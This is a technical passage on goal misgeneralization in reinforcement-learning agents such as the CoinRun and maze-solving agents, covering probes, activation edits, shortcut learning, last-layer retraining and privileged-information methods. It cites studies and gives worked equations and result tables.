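A game agent can pass on unneeded information in a similar way. Its first layers transform the whole image, including the coin, and nothing in training requires the later layers to remove every trace of the coin. Comparing the agent with an untrained network of the same architecture is therefore a useful extra check. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this check for a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the board from the trained network but not from a randomly initialised one, so training must have produced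 the encoding.

### Not found but not absent

The Othello network also shows how a probe can miss information that a network represents. Early work needed nonlinear probes to recover the board, but linear probes were also accurate once researchers labeled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A linear probe trained on black and white labels would have suggested that the network represented the board much less accurately.

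Ramanauskas and Şimşek's green-grid explanation also suggests that a probe's label may not match the feature the agent uses. A probe for "line" could fail on an agent that reliably detects its target by brightness in that grid.

Arghal and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, text maps of grids and asked it to walk to a goal square. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified the contents of squares with 39.1% accuracy and a nonlinear probe with 75.7%. The nonlinear probe had 1,024 hidden units, about the size that memorised so well in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, so some of the gap may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. Still, the nonlinear probe placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, even on 15-by-15 grids.

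They then checked whether the agent's wrong moves on the true grid would have been right on the decoded one, and on average 57.9% were. This would mean many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a wrong goal. However, on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest path, so a fair number of wrong moves would fit a slightly wrong map by chance. The share was 88.4% on fairly open grids and only 37.4% on the most maze-like ones, which is consistent with some of the matches being due to chance.

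Editing the activations gave a less clear answer. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they edited every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the action. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so we learn little from it about which internal representation matters. Single-layer edits had no effect at the positions where the probes had worked. The model might not use the goal's location there, or other copies of it might have overridden the edit.

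Probe accuracy also depends on the layer. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes linear probes for the current subgoal in a model trained on unlabelled recordings of gridworld behaviour. The probes' accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. In a model that reasons before it acts, accuracy also depends on whether the probe is applied before or after the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues could predict GPT-OSS-20B's next action with 41.5% accuracy before it reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, while the map of the grid became harder to decode.

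### The CoinRun agent that asked for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that the CoinRun agent doesn't represent the coin at all. They trained a "weak" agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and an "expert" on levels with the coin moved. They then put the weak agent in the expert's levels and let it ask for help. When it asked, the expert chose its action for that step.

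Trinh and colleagues first had the weak agent ask the expert for help when it was uncertain, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. All five uncertainty measures they tried helped, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, often too late. They then tried an anomaly detector that triggered a request when a scene looked unlike those in training. The detector did better with the agent's penultimate-layer features than with raw images, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. Asking at random worked about as well as the detector and better than the uncertainty measures, probably because it brought in the expert earlier.

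To see how much better a method could do, they trained two helpers directly on the levels with moved coins. Each helper decided at every step whether to use the weak agent's action or the expert's. One received the raw image, and the other received the weak agent's internal features. Both did better than all the earlier methods and even better than the expert playing alone, but they asked at different times:

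| Helper's input | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Coins were often on ledges in its training levels, so asking there was a good strategy for a helper that couldn't detect them. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't capture the coin's existence.

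The comparison is still some evidence that the coin is harder to detect in the agent's features than in raw images. Both helpers had the same reward, but only the one with raw images learned to respond to the coin. If the coin had been just as easy to detect in the agent's features, the other helper would probably have learned to respond to it too.

But the second helper is also an agent trained by reward, and it found a strategy that worked very well without the coin. Its training therefore gave it little incentive to use a faint or awkwardly encoded coin signal, much as the original agent's training gave it no incentive to prefer the coin to the wall. The helper's failure to use the coin is therefore only weak evidence that the signal was absent.

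The two percentages are also inconclusive. The helper asked less than half as often when the coin was present, but this is probably because scenes with and without coins differ in other ways, such as how many ledges they contain. A cleaner comparison would use the same frame twice, once with the coin erased.

The features also came from late in the network, where information that doesn't affect the agent's output is least likely to survive. The 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision* examined another CoinRun agent, also trained with the coin at the end of the level, and found a feature in the third of its five convolutional layers that responded to coins. This feature affected the agent's estimate of future reward. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated it by mistake, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step. The wall may have contributed to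 that mistake, and a feature that needs a wall beside the coin wouldn't help the agent find a coin elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues computed which pixels most affected the original agent's critic. The end wall stood out most, but the coin occasionally did too. The critic's average estimates were about the same with and without a visible coin, so it was at most slightly sensitive to the coin.

Together, these results support only the claim that the coin is hard to recover from the agent's late features, which is weaker than the conclusion Trinh and colleagues draw. To test whether the coin is absent from the agent's representations, an experimenter could train a probe at every layer to distinguish frames with moved coins from copies with the coins erased. Probes on an untrained network would provide a baseline.

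### The cheese channels

The maze agent is a much clearer case of a network that represents the intended goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese placed randomly in the 5-by-5 region at the upper right. Mini and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the fork, and straight-line distance predicted its choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. They take this to mean that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it.

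About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would be close to zero if the channels encoded only the cheese's position.

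A stricter version of the test gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square, the agent's action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The cheese's position matters in the selected channels, but most of the effect of replacing them comes from something else. The averages include many squares where the agent has no real choice, so the test at the fork is more informative.

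Mini and colleagues then redirected the agent. They removed the cheese from the maze and set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to a high value at a target square. The agent often went there. To measure this over many targets, they took the probabilities that the agent gave to each move on the direct path and computed their geometric mean:

$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

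On 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every step had exactly these probabilities, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. The edits worked best for targets near the agent's usual route to the upper right corner. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit.

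The network must therefore have other ways of detecting cheese. *Understanding RL Vision* describes similar redundancy in CoinRun. When the researchers edited the agent's weights to blind it to buzzsaws, the share of levels in which it died by hitting one rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they made the buzzsaws invisible, the share rose to 32.20%. Editing only the representations that researchers happen to have found can underestimate how much the agent relies on a feature.

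Mini and colleagues could also make the agent more likely to head for the upper-right corner. They did this by adding the difference in activations between a maze with a path to the extreme upper right and one without it. Subtracting a similar vector for the cheese made the agent less likely to pursue the cheese. Both edits still worked when combined, which suggests that the network handles the two goals at least partly separately.

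Its training may explain why it differs from the CoinRun agent. The cheese's position varied within the 5-by-5 region, so an agent that could detect the cheese would earn reward sooner than one that only headed for the corner. Langosco and colleagues had also trained networks with the cheese in a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 region. Mini and colleagues found that these networks didn't pursue cheese outside the upper right area, but they didn't probe them for a representation of the cheese.

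### Absent, unused or competing with a proxy

Probes and edits together can separate three explanations for an agent that fails to pursue the coin.

| Diagnosis | Probe for the coin | Effect of erasing the coin from the image | Effect of editing the coin's representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails at every layer | None | Nothing to edit |
| Present but unused | Succeeds | None on the action | None on the action |
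| Used alongside a proxy | Succeeds | Changes some actions | Changes some actions |

Erasing the coin from the image is the best test of whether the agent uses it, because this removes every internal copy of the information about the coin at once. If an edit inside the network has no effect, it may have missed some of those copies. However, erasing the coin can't distinguish between the first two diagnoses, so we also need a probe.

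The maze network belongs in the third row. The CoinRun agent belongs in the first or second, apart from the slight attraction to visible coins that Langosco and colleagues measured, but nobody has yet run the probe that would show which. Image classifiers often belong in the second or third row, since they can learn the intended features even while favouring misleading ones, as O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) note in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*.

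The effect of an auxiliary loss depends on whether the agent's representation already encodes the coin's position. If the coin is absent from the representation, a head that predicts its position will start with a high loss, and the gradient will push the encoder to add it. If the position is already easy to decode, the head can learn to predict it with little change to the encoder. The loss then falls quickly, and the readout receives much the same representation as before.

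## Why a feature the agent represents may go unused

An agent can encode the coin's position accurately and still run past the coin, because its readout may give that information too little weight. An example with two features and a linear readout shows how this happens.

### A worked example

Let $c$ be the intended feature and $p$ the proxy. Each is $+1$ or $-1$, and so is the correct action $y$. In confounded training all three always agree. The encoder represents $c$ with strength 1 and $p$ with strength 3, so the readout receives $z=(c,\,3p)$ and computes the score

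$$f=w_1c+3w_2p.$$

The agent takes action $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Both weights start at zero.

Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of $yz$ to the weights. Since $yc=yp=1$ on every training example, $yz$ is always $(1,3)$. The weights therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 3 throughout training, and for some positive $k$,

$$w=k(1,3),\qquad f=k(c+9p).$$

A feature's strength counts twice because a stronger feature gets a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger number. When $c$ and $p$ disagree, $c$ contributes 1 and $p$ contributes 9 in the opposite direction, so the agent follows the proxy.

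If we raise the strength of $c$ to 4 and train the readout again from zero, the contributions become 16 and 9, and the agent follows the intended feature. For strengths $a$ and $b$ the score is $k(a^2c+b^2p)$, so the two features contribute equally when $a=b$, which here means raising $c$ to a strength of 3. Raising $c$ from 1 to only 2 would make it easier for a probe to detect through noise, but the contributions would be 4 and 9, and the agent would make the same choices as before. We couldn't detect this problem from training behaviour either, because the agent acts correctly on every training example at any of these strengths.

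A designer could also weaken the proxy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a similar two-feature model and splits the error on the hardest cases into one term for each feature. Reducing that error means both suppressing the proxy and strengthening the intended feature.

The proxy also limits the weight the readout learns to give $c$. With squared loss, training stops when $f=y$, which happens at $k=0.1$, so $c$ ends with a weight of 0.1. Without the proxy, the weight would have reached 1. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect in networks trained with cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example produces little gradient for learning any other.

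Suppose next that the features agree in only a fraction $q$ of the training examples, and that $c$ always gives the correct action. The first update is now proportional to $(a,\,b(2q-1))$, so the agent starts out following the proxy if

$$b^2(2q-1)>a^2.$$

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a condition of the same form for a simplified model of wide networks. With the original strengths and 5% conflicting examples, the two sides are 8.1 and 1. If training continues long enough, the readout drops the proxy completely, because only $c$ is always right. But with squared loss and small steps, getting the conflicting examples right takes about nine times as long as bringing the agreeing examples to 90% of their target score.

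If the proxy conflicts with the correct action in half the examples, it carries no information about which action is correct. Its average gradient is zero from the start, so a new readout gives it no weight, however strong the proxy is.

The example leaves out, among other things, that the encoder trains too, and that the feature with the larger readout weight sends the larger gradient back to it. If gradient descent can also adjust the two strengths, they grow in proportion and the contributions stay at 1 to 9. With another layer of adjustable scales in between, both starting at 1, the proxy's relative contribution grows. A deep network can also rescale features between the layer where a designer attaches supervision and the readout, so a strength of 4 at one layer doesn't guarantee any particular strength at the next.

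### Strength and simplicity in trained networks

No single number measures a real feature's strength, so researchers speak of its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract and use it. They distinguish this from its predictivity, meaning how often it matches the label. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists competing ideas of what makes a feature simple and therefore more available. A simple feature might vary slowly across inputs, depend on only a few directions in the input, or be easy for a linear probe to decode before training begins.

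In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied how available a feature was separately from how well it predicted the label. They hid two features in a 100-dimensional input and multiplied one by a larger factor than the other. The intended feature matched the label 90% of the time. Networks with a hidden layer relied too heavily on the amplified feature, including when it was amplified 64 times as much as the other and matched the label only 85% of the time, and deeper networks were more biased towards it. The same effect appeared in images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, where an image classifier favoured whichever shape was larger.

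Linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments, unlike in the worked example. Their training data included cases where the two features disagreed, and training could undo the difference in scale by correcting errors on those cases. Confounded training data has no such cases, so training can't correct the difference this way.

Including a few training examples where the shortcut and the reliable feature disagree isn't always enough to make a linear model use the reliable feature. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), a linear classifier with access to a perfectly reliable feature reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% at test, even after 40,000 passes through the data. It used the shortcut wherever that worked and fitted the remaining examples using noise. The same model used the reliable feature and reached perfect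 test accuracy when trained with a loss that controlled the margin (how far the score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary).

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that controlling the margin isn't always enough. They analyse linear networks whose training data falls into clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on cluster $k$ after training has size

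$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k m_k}{V+\pi_k m_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Take $m_k=1$. If $V=1$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If $V=0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. When examples vary a lot within their clusters, the most common kind of example therefore keeps most of its influence even after training has converged.

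### Retraining only the last layer

If the readout is the problem, fixing it should not require changing the encoder. Researchers have tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the proxy. The background matches the type of bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

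Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 93.7%. They then trained a network on a version in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on grey backgrounds. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds even under fully confounded training, but the background could override that information in its predictions.

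They then froze the encoder, discarded the last layer, and trained a new one on held-out data in which every group was equally common. The table compares the result with group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst and needs group labels for all the training data.

| Dataset and task | Proxy | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
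| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of an identity group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The new layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the datasets and somewhat worse on MultiNLI. But average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the proxy helps on typical examples.

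In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO produces a better encoder. They gave networks trained in different ways a new last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was originally 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new last layers, it was 91.1% and 90%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the specialised training methods kept an advantage of more than one or two percentage points. Group DRO therefore mostly improved the weighting of features the encoder already had.

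Later work identified the balanced data as the main cause of the gain. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied how common the minority groups were in the original training data and in the data for the new layer. Retraining helped substantially when the new data was better balanced than the old, but gave little or no gain when it was equally unbalanced. This matches the worked example, where retraining the readout from zero on confounded data would again give weights in the ratio 1 to 3.

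Retraining the last layer isn't always enough, and sometimes the encoder needs to change too. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. When the two conflicted in an image, a standard network chose by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images whose original textures had been replaced. Training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

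### When the encoder learns the feature badly

Results with perfectly confounded data are especially relevant to agents, and they are mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained classifiers on pairs of stacked images, with an easy digit on top as the proxy and a harder image below as the intended feature. When the two always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer trained on balanced data still recovered the intended feature well if the lower image was another digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the proxy agreed with the label in 99% of training examples instead of all of them, the new layer worked well for the photographs too.

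Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, offer an explanation for why a few conflicting examples matter so much. In their main experiments, each feature is the parity of several bits (whether an even or odd number of them are set), and using more bits makes it harder to learn. Once a network has made the best possible use of the proxy, the gradient for learning the intended feature shrinks by a factor of

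$$4q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is again the fraction of examples in which the two agree. The factor is 0.19 at 95% agreement, 0.04 at 99%, and zero at 100%. A simpler proxy makes matters worse because the network learns it sooner, so the gradient shrinks earlier. With unlimited data, their networks eventually learned the intended feature even at 99% agreement, but with limited data the delay led to worse performance.

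They also found that separate groups of neurons learned the two features. Retraining the last layer worked by reducing the weights on the proxy's neurons relative to those on the other neurons.

Noise can also stop the encoder from learning the intended feature well. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, study a linear network in which both features predict the label imperfectly. If $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ are the noise variances for the intended feature and the proxy, the best solution in training gives the intended feature a share

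$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_p^2}$$

of the weight. If the intended feature's noise has twice the standard deviation of the proxy's, that share is only a fifth. A new readout then has to amplify a weak signal, and it amplifies the proxy's noise along with it.

Ye and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in Waterbirds and then fitting a new last layer. Training the encoder on Waterbirds, rather than leaving it as pretrained, raised worst-group accuracy by 1.81 percentage points when no labels were flipped but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were. They prevented most of this loss by freezing a set of features chosen without using the labels and training the rest as usual. At 10% flipped, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training.

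### Proxies that stay in the representation

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show why checking that a probe can no longer find the proxy can be a misleading way to confirm a change of rule. They trained language models to judge how two sentences relate, using data with two proxies: the number of words the sentences shared, and a pair of exclamation marks that they added mostly to examples with one label. They then applied three debiasing methods and measured how easily a probe could extract each proxy, using a score based on how much the representation helps to compress the proxy's labels.

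Shared words had a score of 3.5 after ordinary training and between 3.6 and 4.2 after debiasing, so they became slightly easier to extract. The score for exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2 when the researchers balanced the data by dropping examples, but changed little under the other two methods.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the correct answer depends on the feature. Exclamation marks are irrelevant to the answer. Shared words don't settle the answer alone, but changing them often changes it, so a good model has to track them. When they removed information about shared words from the representation, accuracy on the hardest group fell sharply, while removing information about exclamation marks had little effect. The end wall in CoinRun probably resembles the shared words, since an agent that pursues the coin still has to track where the walls are.

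Even an irrelevant proxy can be hard to remove. In the worked example, $c$ and $p$ occupy separate coordinates, but *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) found bird and background mixed together in pretrained networks. A readout trained on one network's representation of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 neurons that responded most to the bird relative to the background raised this to 67.7%. Learning a transformation that separated the two, then keeping only the main components of the bird part, raised it to 81.7%. But a readout trained on the original representation did about as well, reaching about 82.9%, when its training set was about the same size as the original but had equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. The best removal method still needed background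 labels for its training images.

### Trying the readout first

If a probe finds the coin in an agent's representation, the designer should try freezing the encoder and retraining the readout on some levels with the coin moved. This may take very little data. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a readout on a balanced subset of the 1,199 validation images in Waterbirds. An experiment on representation supervision also needs this retraining as a baseline, because if a new readout alone changes the goal, the representation wasn't the problem.

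Fazla and Hashemi search existing data for informative conflicting examples without using group labels. They train one model to rely on the proxy, train another to learn what remains, and use the losses of both to choose examples. Ordinary training on the chosen tenth of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy 11.33 percentage points higher than ordinary training on the full dataset. Qiu and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can fail when a network learns the proxy and the intended feature at the same time. Fully confounded data contains no conflicting examples, so representation supervision would have to push the intended feature past the break-even point on its own.

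These results also come from classifiers, and an agent trained by reward may not encode what a classifier does. The Waterbirds networks got much of their information about birds from pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to a pretrained network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Training the encoder on Waterbirds as well raised this only to 92.9%. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive. A game agent trained from scratch learns only from reward, which doesn't separate the coin from the wall in confounded levels. The CoinRun agent's late features may therefore not encode the coin, in which case a new readout could not use it.

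Agents may also do more of their computation before the last layer. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues probed had already formed a plan in its internal layers. If a CoinRun agent did something similar, its readout might receive the coin's position and a route to the end of the level, and a new linear readout could not easily turn these into a route to the coin. The designer would then have to retrain some of the earlier layers too, even though a probe could find the coin.

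## Choosing privileged information and where to attach it

If a new readout doesn't make the CoinRun agent go for the coin, the designer has to change the encoder. An obvious choice is to train the encoder on the game's record of the coin's position. There are several ways to use that record, but some don't train the encoder on it.

### Slack and teachers

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced learning using privileged information in 2009. They replaced the usual training pair $(x,y)$ with a triplet $(x,x^\star,y)$, where $x^\star$ is the privileged information. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a biopsy, where $x$ is the image, $x^\star$ is an oncologist's report on it, and $y$ indicates whether the tissue is cancerous. In CoinRun, $x$ would be a frame, $x^\star$ the coin's coordinates and $y$ the correct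 action.

Vapnik and Vashist's method, SVM+, modifies the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Since few datasets separate perfectly, the ordinary version gives each training example a slack $\xi_i$, the amount by which it falls short of the margin, and solves

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

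SVM+ computes the slacks from the privileged information instead of fitting each one freely:

$$\xi_i=w^\star\cdot x_i^\star+b^\star.$$

The slack measures how hard an example is, as Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) explain in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*. If an oracle supplied the true slacks, the classifier would approach the best possible one at a rate of $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$, so 100 examples could be as useful as 10,000 without the oracle. SVM+ uses $x^\star$ in place of the oracle.

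This only lets $x^\star$ affect how much each training example counts. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, cite a proof that an ordinary support vector machine with suitably weighted examples can reproduce any SVM+ solution. Reweighting can't help when training is fully confounded. In the two-feature example, every training example pushed the readout's weights in the direction $(1,3)$, and reweighting the examples doesn't change that direction.

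Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose generalized distillation, which works with any kind of model. They train a teacher $f_t$ to predict $y$ from $x^\star$, then soften its predictions with a temperature $T$ to get $s_i=\sigma(f_t(x_i^\star)/T)$, where $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities. A student $f_s$, which receives only $x$, then minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

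Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the student imitates the teacher rather than fitting the true labels.

A student may not learn to seek the coin even if its teacher knows where the coin is. In the confounded levels, the student can match all of the teacher's actions by relying on the wall instead of the coin. The student therefore needs some training in levels where the coin has moved, because those are the only levels where the teacher acts differently from an agent that runs to the end.

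Lopez-Paz and colleagues also consider predicting $x^\star$ from $x$ and using the prediction as an extra feature. They think this could be cumbersome because, for example, writing a medical report from an image is probably harder than classifying the image. This objection is weaker when $x^\star$ is a pair of coordinates.

### Where the gradient goes

| Where $x^\star$ enters | Extra training signal | Does that signal's gradient reach the policy's encoder? |
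|---|---|---|
| Policy's input | None | No extra gradient; the task loss still trains the encoder |
| Auxiliary output | Predict $x^\star$ from the representation | Yes, unless a stop-gradient blocks it |
| Teacher's target | Match the actions of a teacher that has $x^\star$ | Yes, by way of the readout |
| Critic with separate parameters | None for the policy; the critic predicts future reward using $x^\star$ | No |
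| Critic that shares the encoder | Predict future reward using $x^\star$ | Yes, unless a stop-gradient blocks it |

If the policy receives the coin's coordinates as an input, it doesn't need to learn to find the coin in the image, and someone must supply the coordinates whenever the agent is used. An auxiliary output instead trains the encoder to extract the coordinates from the image. A teacher's target trains both the encoder and the readout, so it is better than an auxiliary output for an agent that already encodes the coin but doesn't use it, provided that training includes levels where the coin has been moved.

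A critic's effect depends on how the designer connects it to the policy. In *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), a walking robot's policy receives estimates of the terrain and its own velocity, while the critic receives the true values. The policy and critic have separate parameters, so the critic's loss has no gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead describes an agent whose policy and critic share convolutional layers that only the critic's loss updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's loss dominates a shared representation, the features may become good for predicting reward but poor for choosing actions.

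*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin and McInroe, 2025) found that when the policy and critic are separate networks, the critic's representation specialises in value and in how the environment changes, while the policy's focuses on information relevant to its actions. Finding that a separate critic encodes the coin would therefore tell us little about whether the policy does.

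### Input or output: In-N-Out

*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares using the same auxiliary information, $x^\star$, as an input and as an output. It assumes a few labelled examples from one distribution, plus many unlabelled examples from both that distribution and the test distribution. Every example comes with $x^\star$. The input model also receives $x^\star$ at test time, so for that model the information isn't strictly privileged.

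Their baseline ignores $x^\star$. The input model predicts $y$ from $x$ and $x^\star$ together. The output model first learns to predict $x^\star$ from $x$ on all the unlabelled data, then learns to predict $y$ from the resulting representation.

In their theoretical setting, everything is linear:

$$w=Bx,\qquad y=\theta_w\cdot w+\theta_u\cdot u+\epsilon,\qquad x^\star=Aw+Cu.$$

The vector $w$ holds a few features of the input, $u$ is a variable that $x$ doesn't reveal, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The input model can recover $u$ from $x$ and $x^\star$, so with enough data it beats the baseline in distribution. However, its estimate of the weight on $x^\star$ will be slightly off, which produces large errors if $u$ varies much more at test time than in training. Xie and colleagues show that in some problems, for any number of training examples, there is a test distribution on which the input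 model does worse than the baseline.

Their main theorem shows that the output model's expected error is never higher than the baseline's, whatever the test distributions of $x$ and $u$, as long as the equations above still hold. This is because learning to predict $x^\star$ recovers $w$, which leaves fewer weights to estimate from the scarce labelled examples.

The theorem requires that no input feature be an exact linear function of the others, so it doesn't cover fully confounded training, such as when a coin and a wall always coincide. Its readout also receives only $w$, whereas an ordinary auxiliary loss leaves the rest of the representation in place.

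The two-feature example illustrates this second point. Suppose the designer first trains the encoder to predict $c$ from data in which $c$ and $p$ vary separately, and the representation can hold only one number. That number will be $c$, so a readout trained on confounded rewards has to use it. If the representation can hold a second number, the encoder may keep $p$ there, and the readout may go back to following the proxy.

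Xie and colleagues' combined method, In-N-Out, uses the input model to label the unlabelled in-distribution examples, then fine-tunes the output model on the real and generated labels together. They tested all four methods on three datasets:

- **CelebA:** The model classifies celebrities by gender, with seven attributes such as makeup and beards as $x^\star$. The out-of-distribution photographs show people wearing hats.
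- **Cropland:** The model decides whether a satellite image shows mostly cropland. The auxiliary information is the location and some vegetation measurements. Training uses Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the out-of-distribution test uses Indiana and Kentucky.
- **Landcover:** The model identifies the type of land from satellite measurements over time, with climate data as $x^\star$. Training uses places outside Africa, and the out-of-distribution test uses Africa.

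The table gives accuracy in distribution, then out of distribution.

| Method | CelebA | Cropland | Landcover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.5%, 72.6% | 94.5%, 90.3% | 75.9%, 58.3% |
| $x^\star$ as input | 92.4%, 77.4% | 95.3%, 84.2% | 76.6%, 54.8% |
| $x^\star$ as output | 94.0%, 77.7% | 95.1%, 91.6% | 72.5%, 61.0% |
| In-N-Out | 93.4%, 79.4% | 95.5%, 91.9% | 77.4%, 61.5% |

Using $x^\star$ as an input improved in-distribution accuracy on all three datasets but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy on both satellite datasets. Predicting $x^\star$ as an output improved out-of-distribution accuracy on all three, though the gain on Landcover is less certain because its 90% interval slightly overlaps the baseline's. Predicting $x^\star$ also lowered in-distribution accuracy on Landcover by 3.4 points.

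The choice of information made a large difference. When Xie and colleagues dropped location from the Cropland inputs and kept the vegetation measurements, out-of-distribution accuracy was 1.5 points above the baseline rather than 6 points below. Location had worked as a shortcut that helped the model interpolate between familiar places but not generalize to new ones.

The choice of training examples for the output model also mattered. In a smaller Landcover experiment, training it to predict $x^\star$ only on in-distribution examples gave an out-of-distribution accuracy of 57.7%. Using the same number of out-of-distribution examples gave 59.3%, and a mixture of the two gave 59.8%. Cropland showed no significant difference, perhaps because neighbouring states are more alike than continents.

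For an agent, this suggests training the auxiliary head on scenes where the goal and the proxy differ. Those scenes need labels for $x^\star$ but no rewards or demonstrated actions. For example, a robot's designer could photograph the objects in new arrangements and label their positions without recording new demonstrations.

Predicting the coin's position has a close parallel in image classification. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) repeated the labelling of ImageNet and recorded where people clicked when they selected an image. About 83% of the clicks landed on the object. Training a classifier to predict the click's position along with the label made it more accurate and less reliant on backgrounds, even though the clicks marked the object's location only roughly and came from one person per image.

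### Why some reported gains disappear

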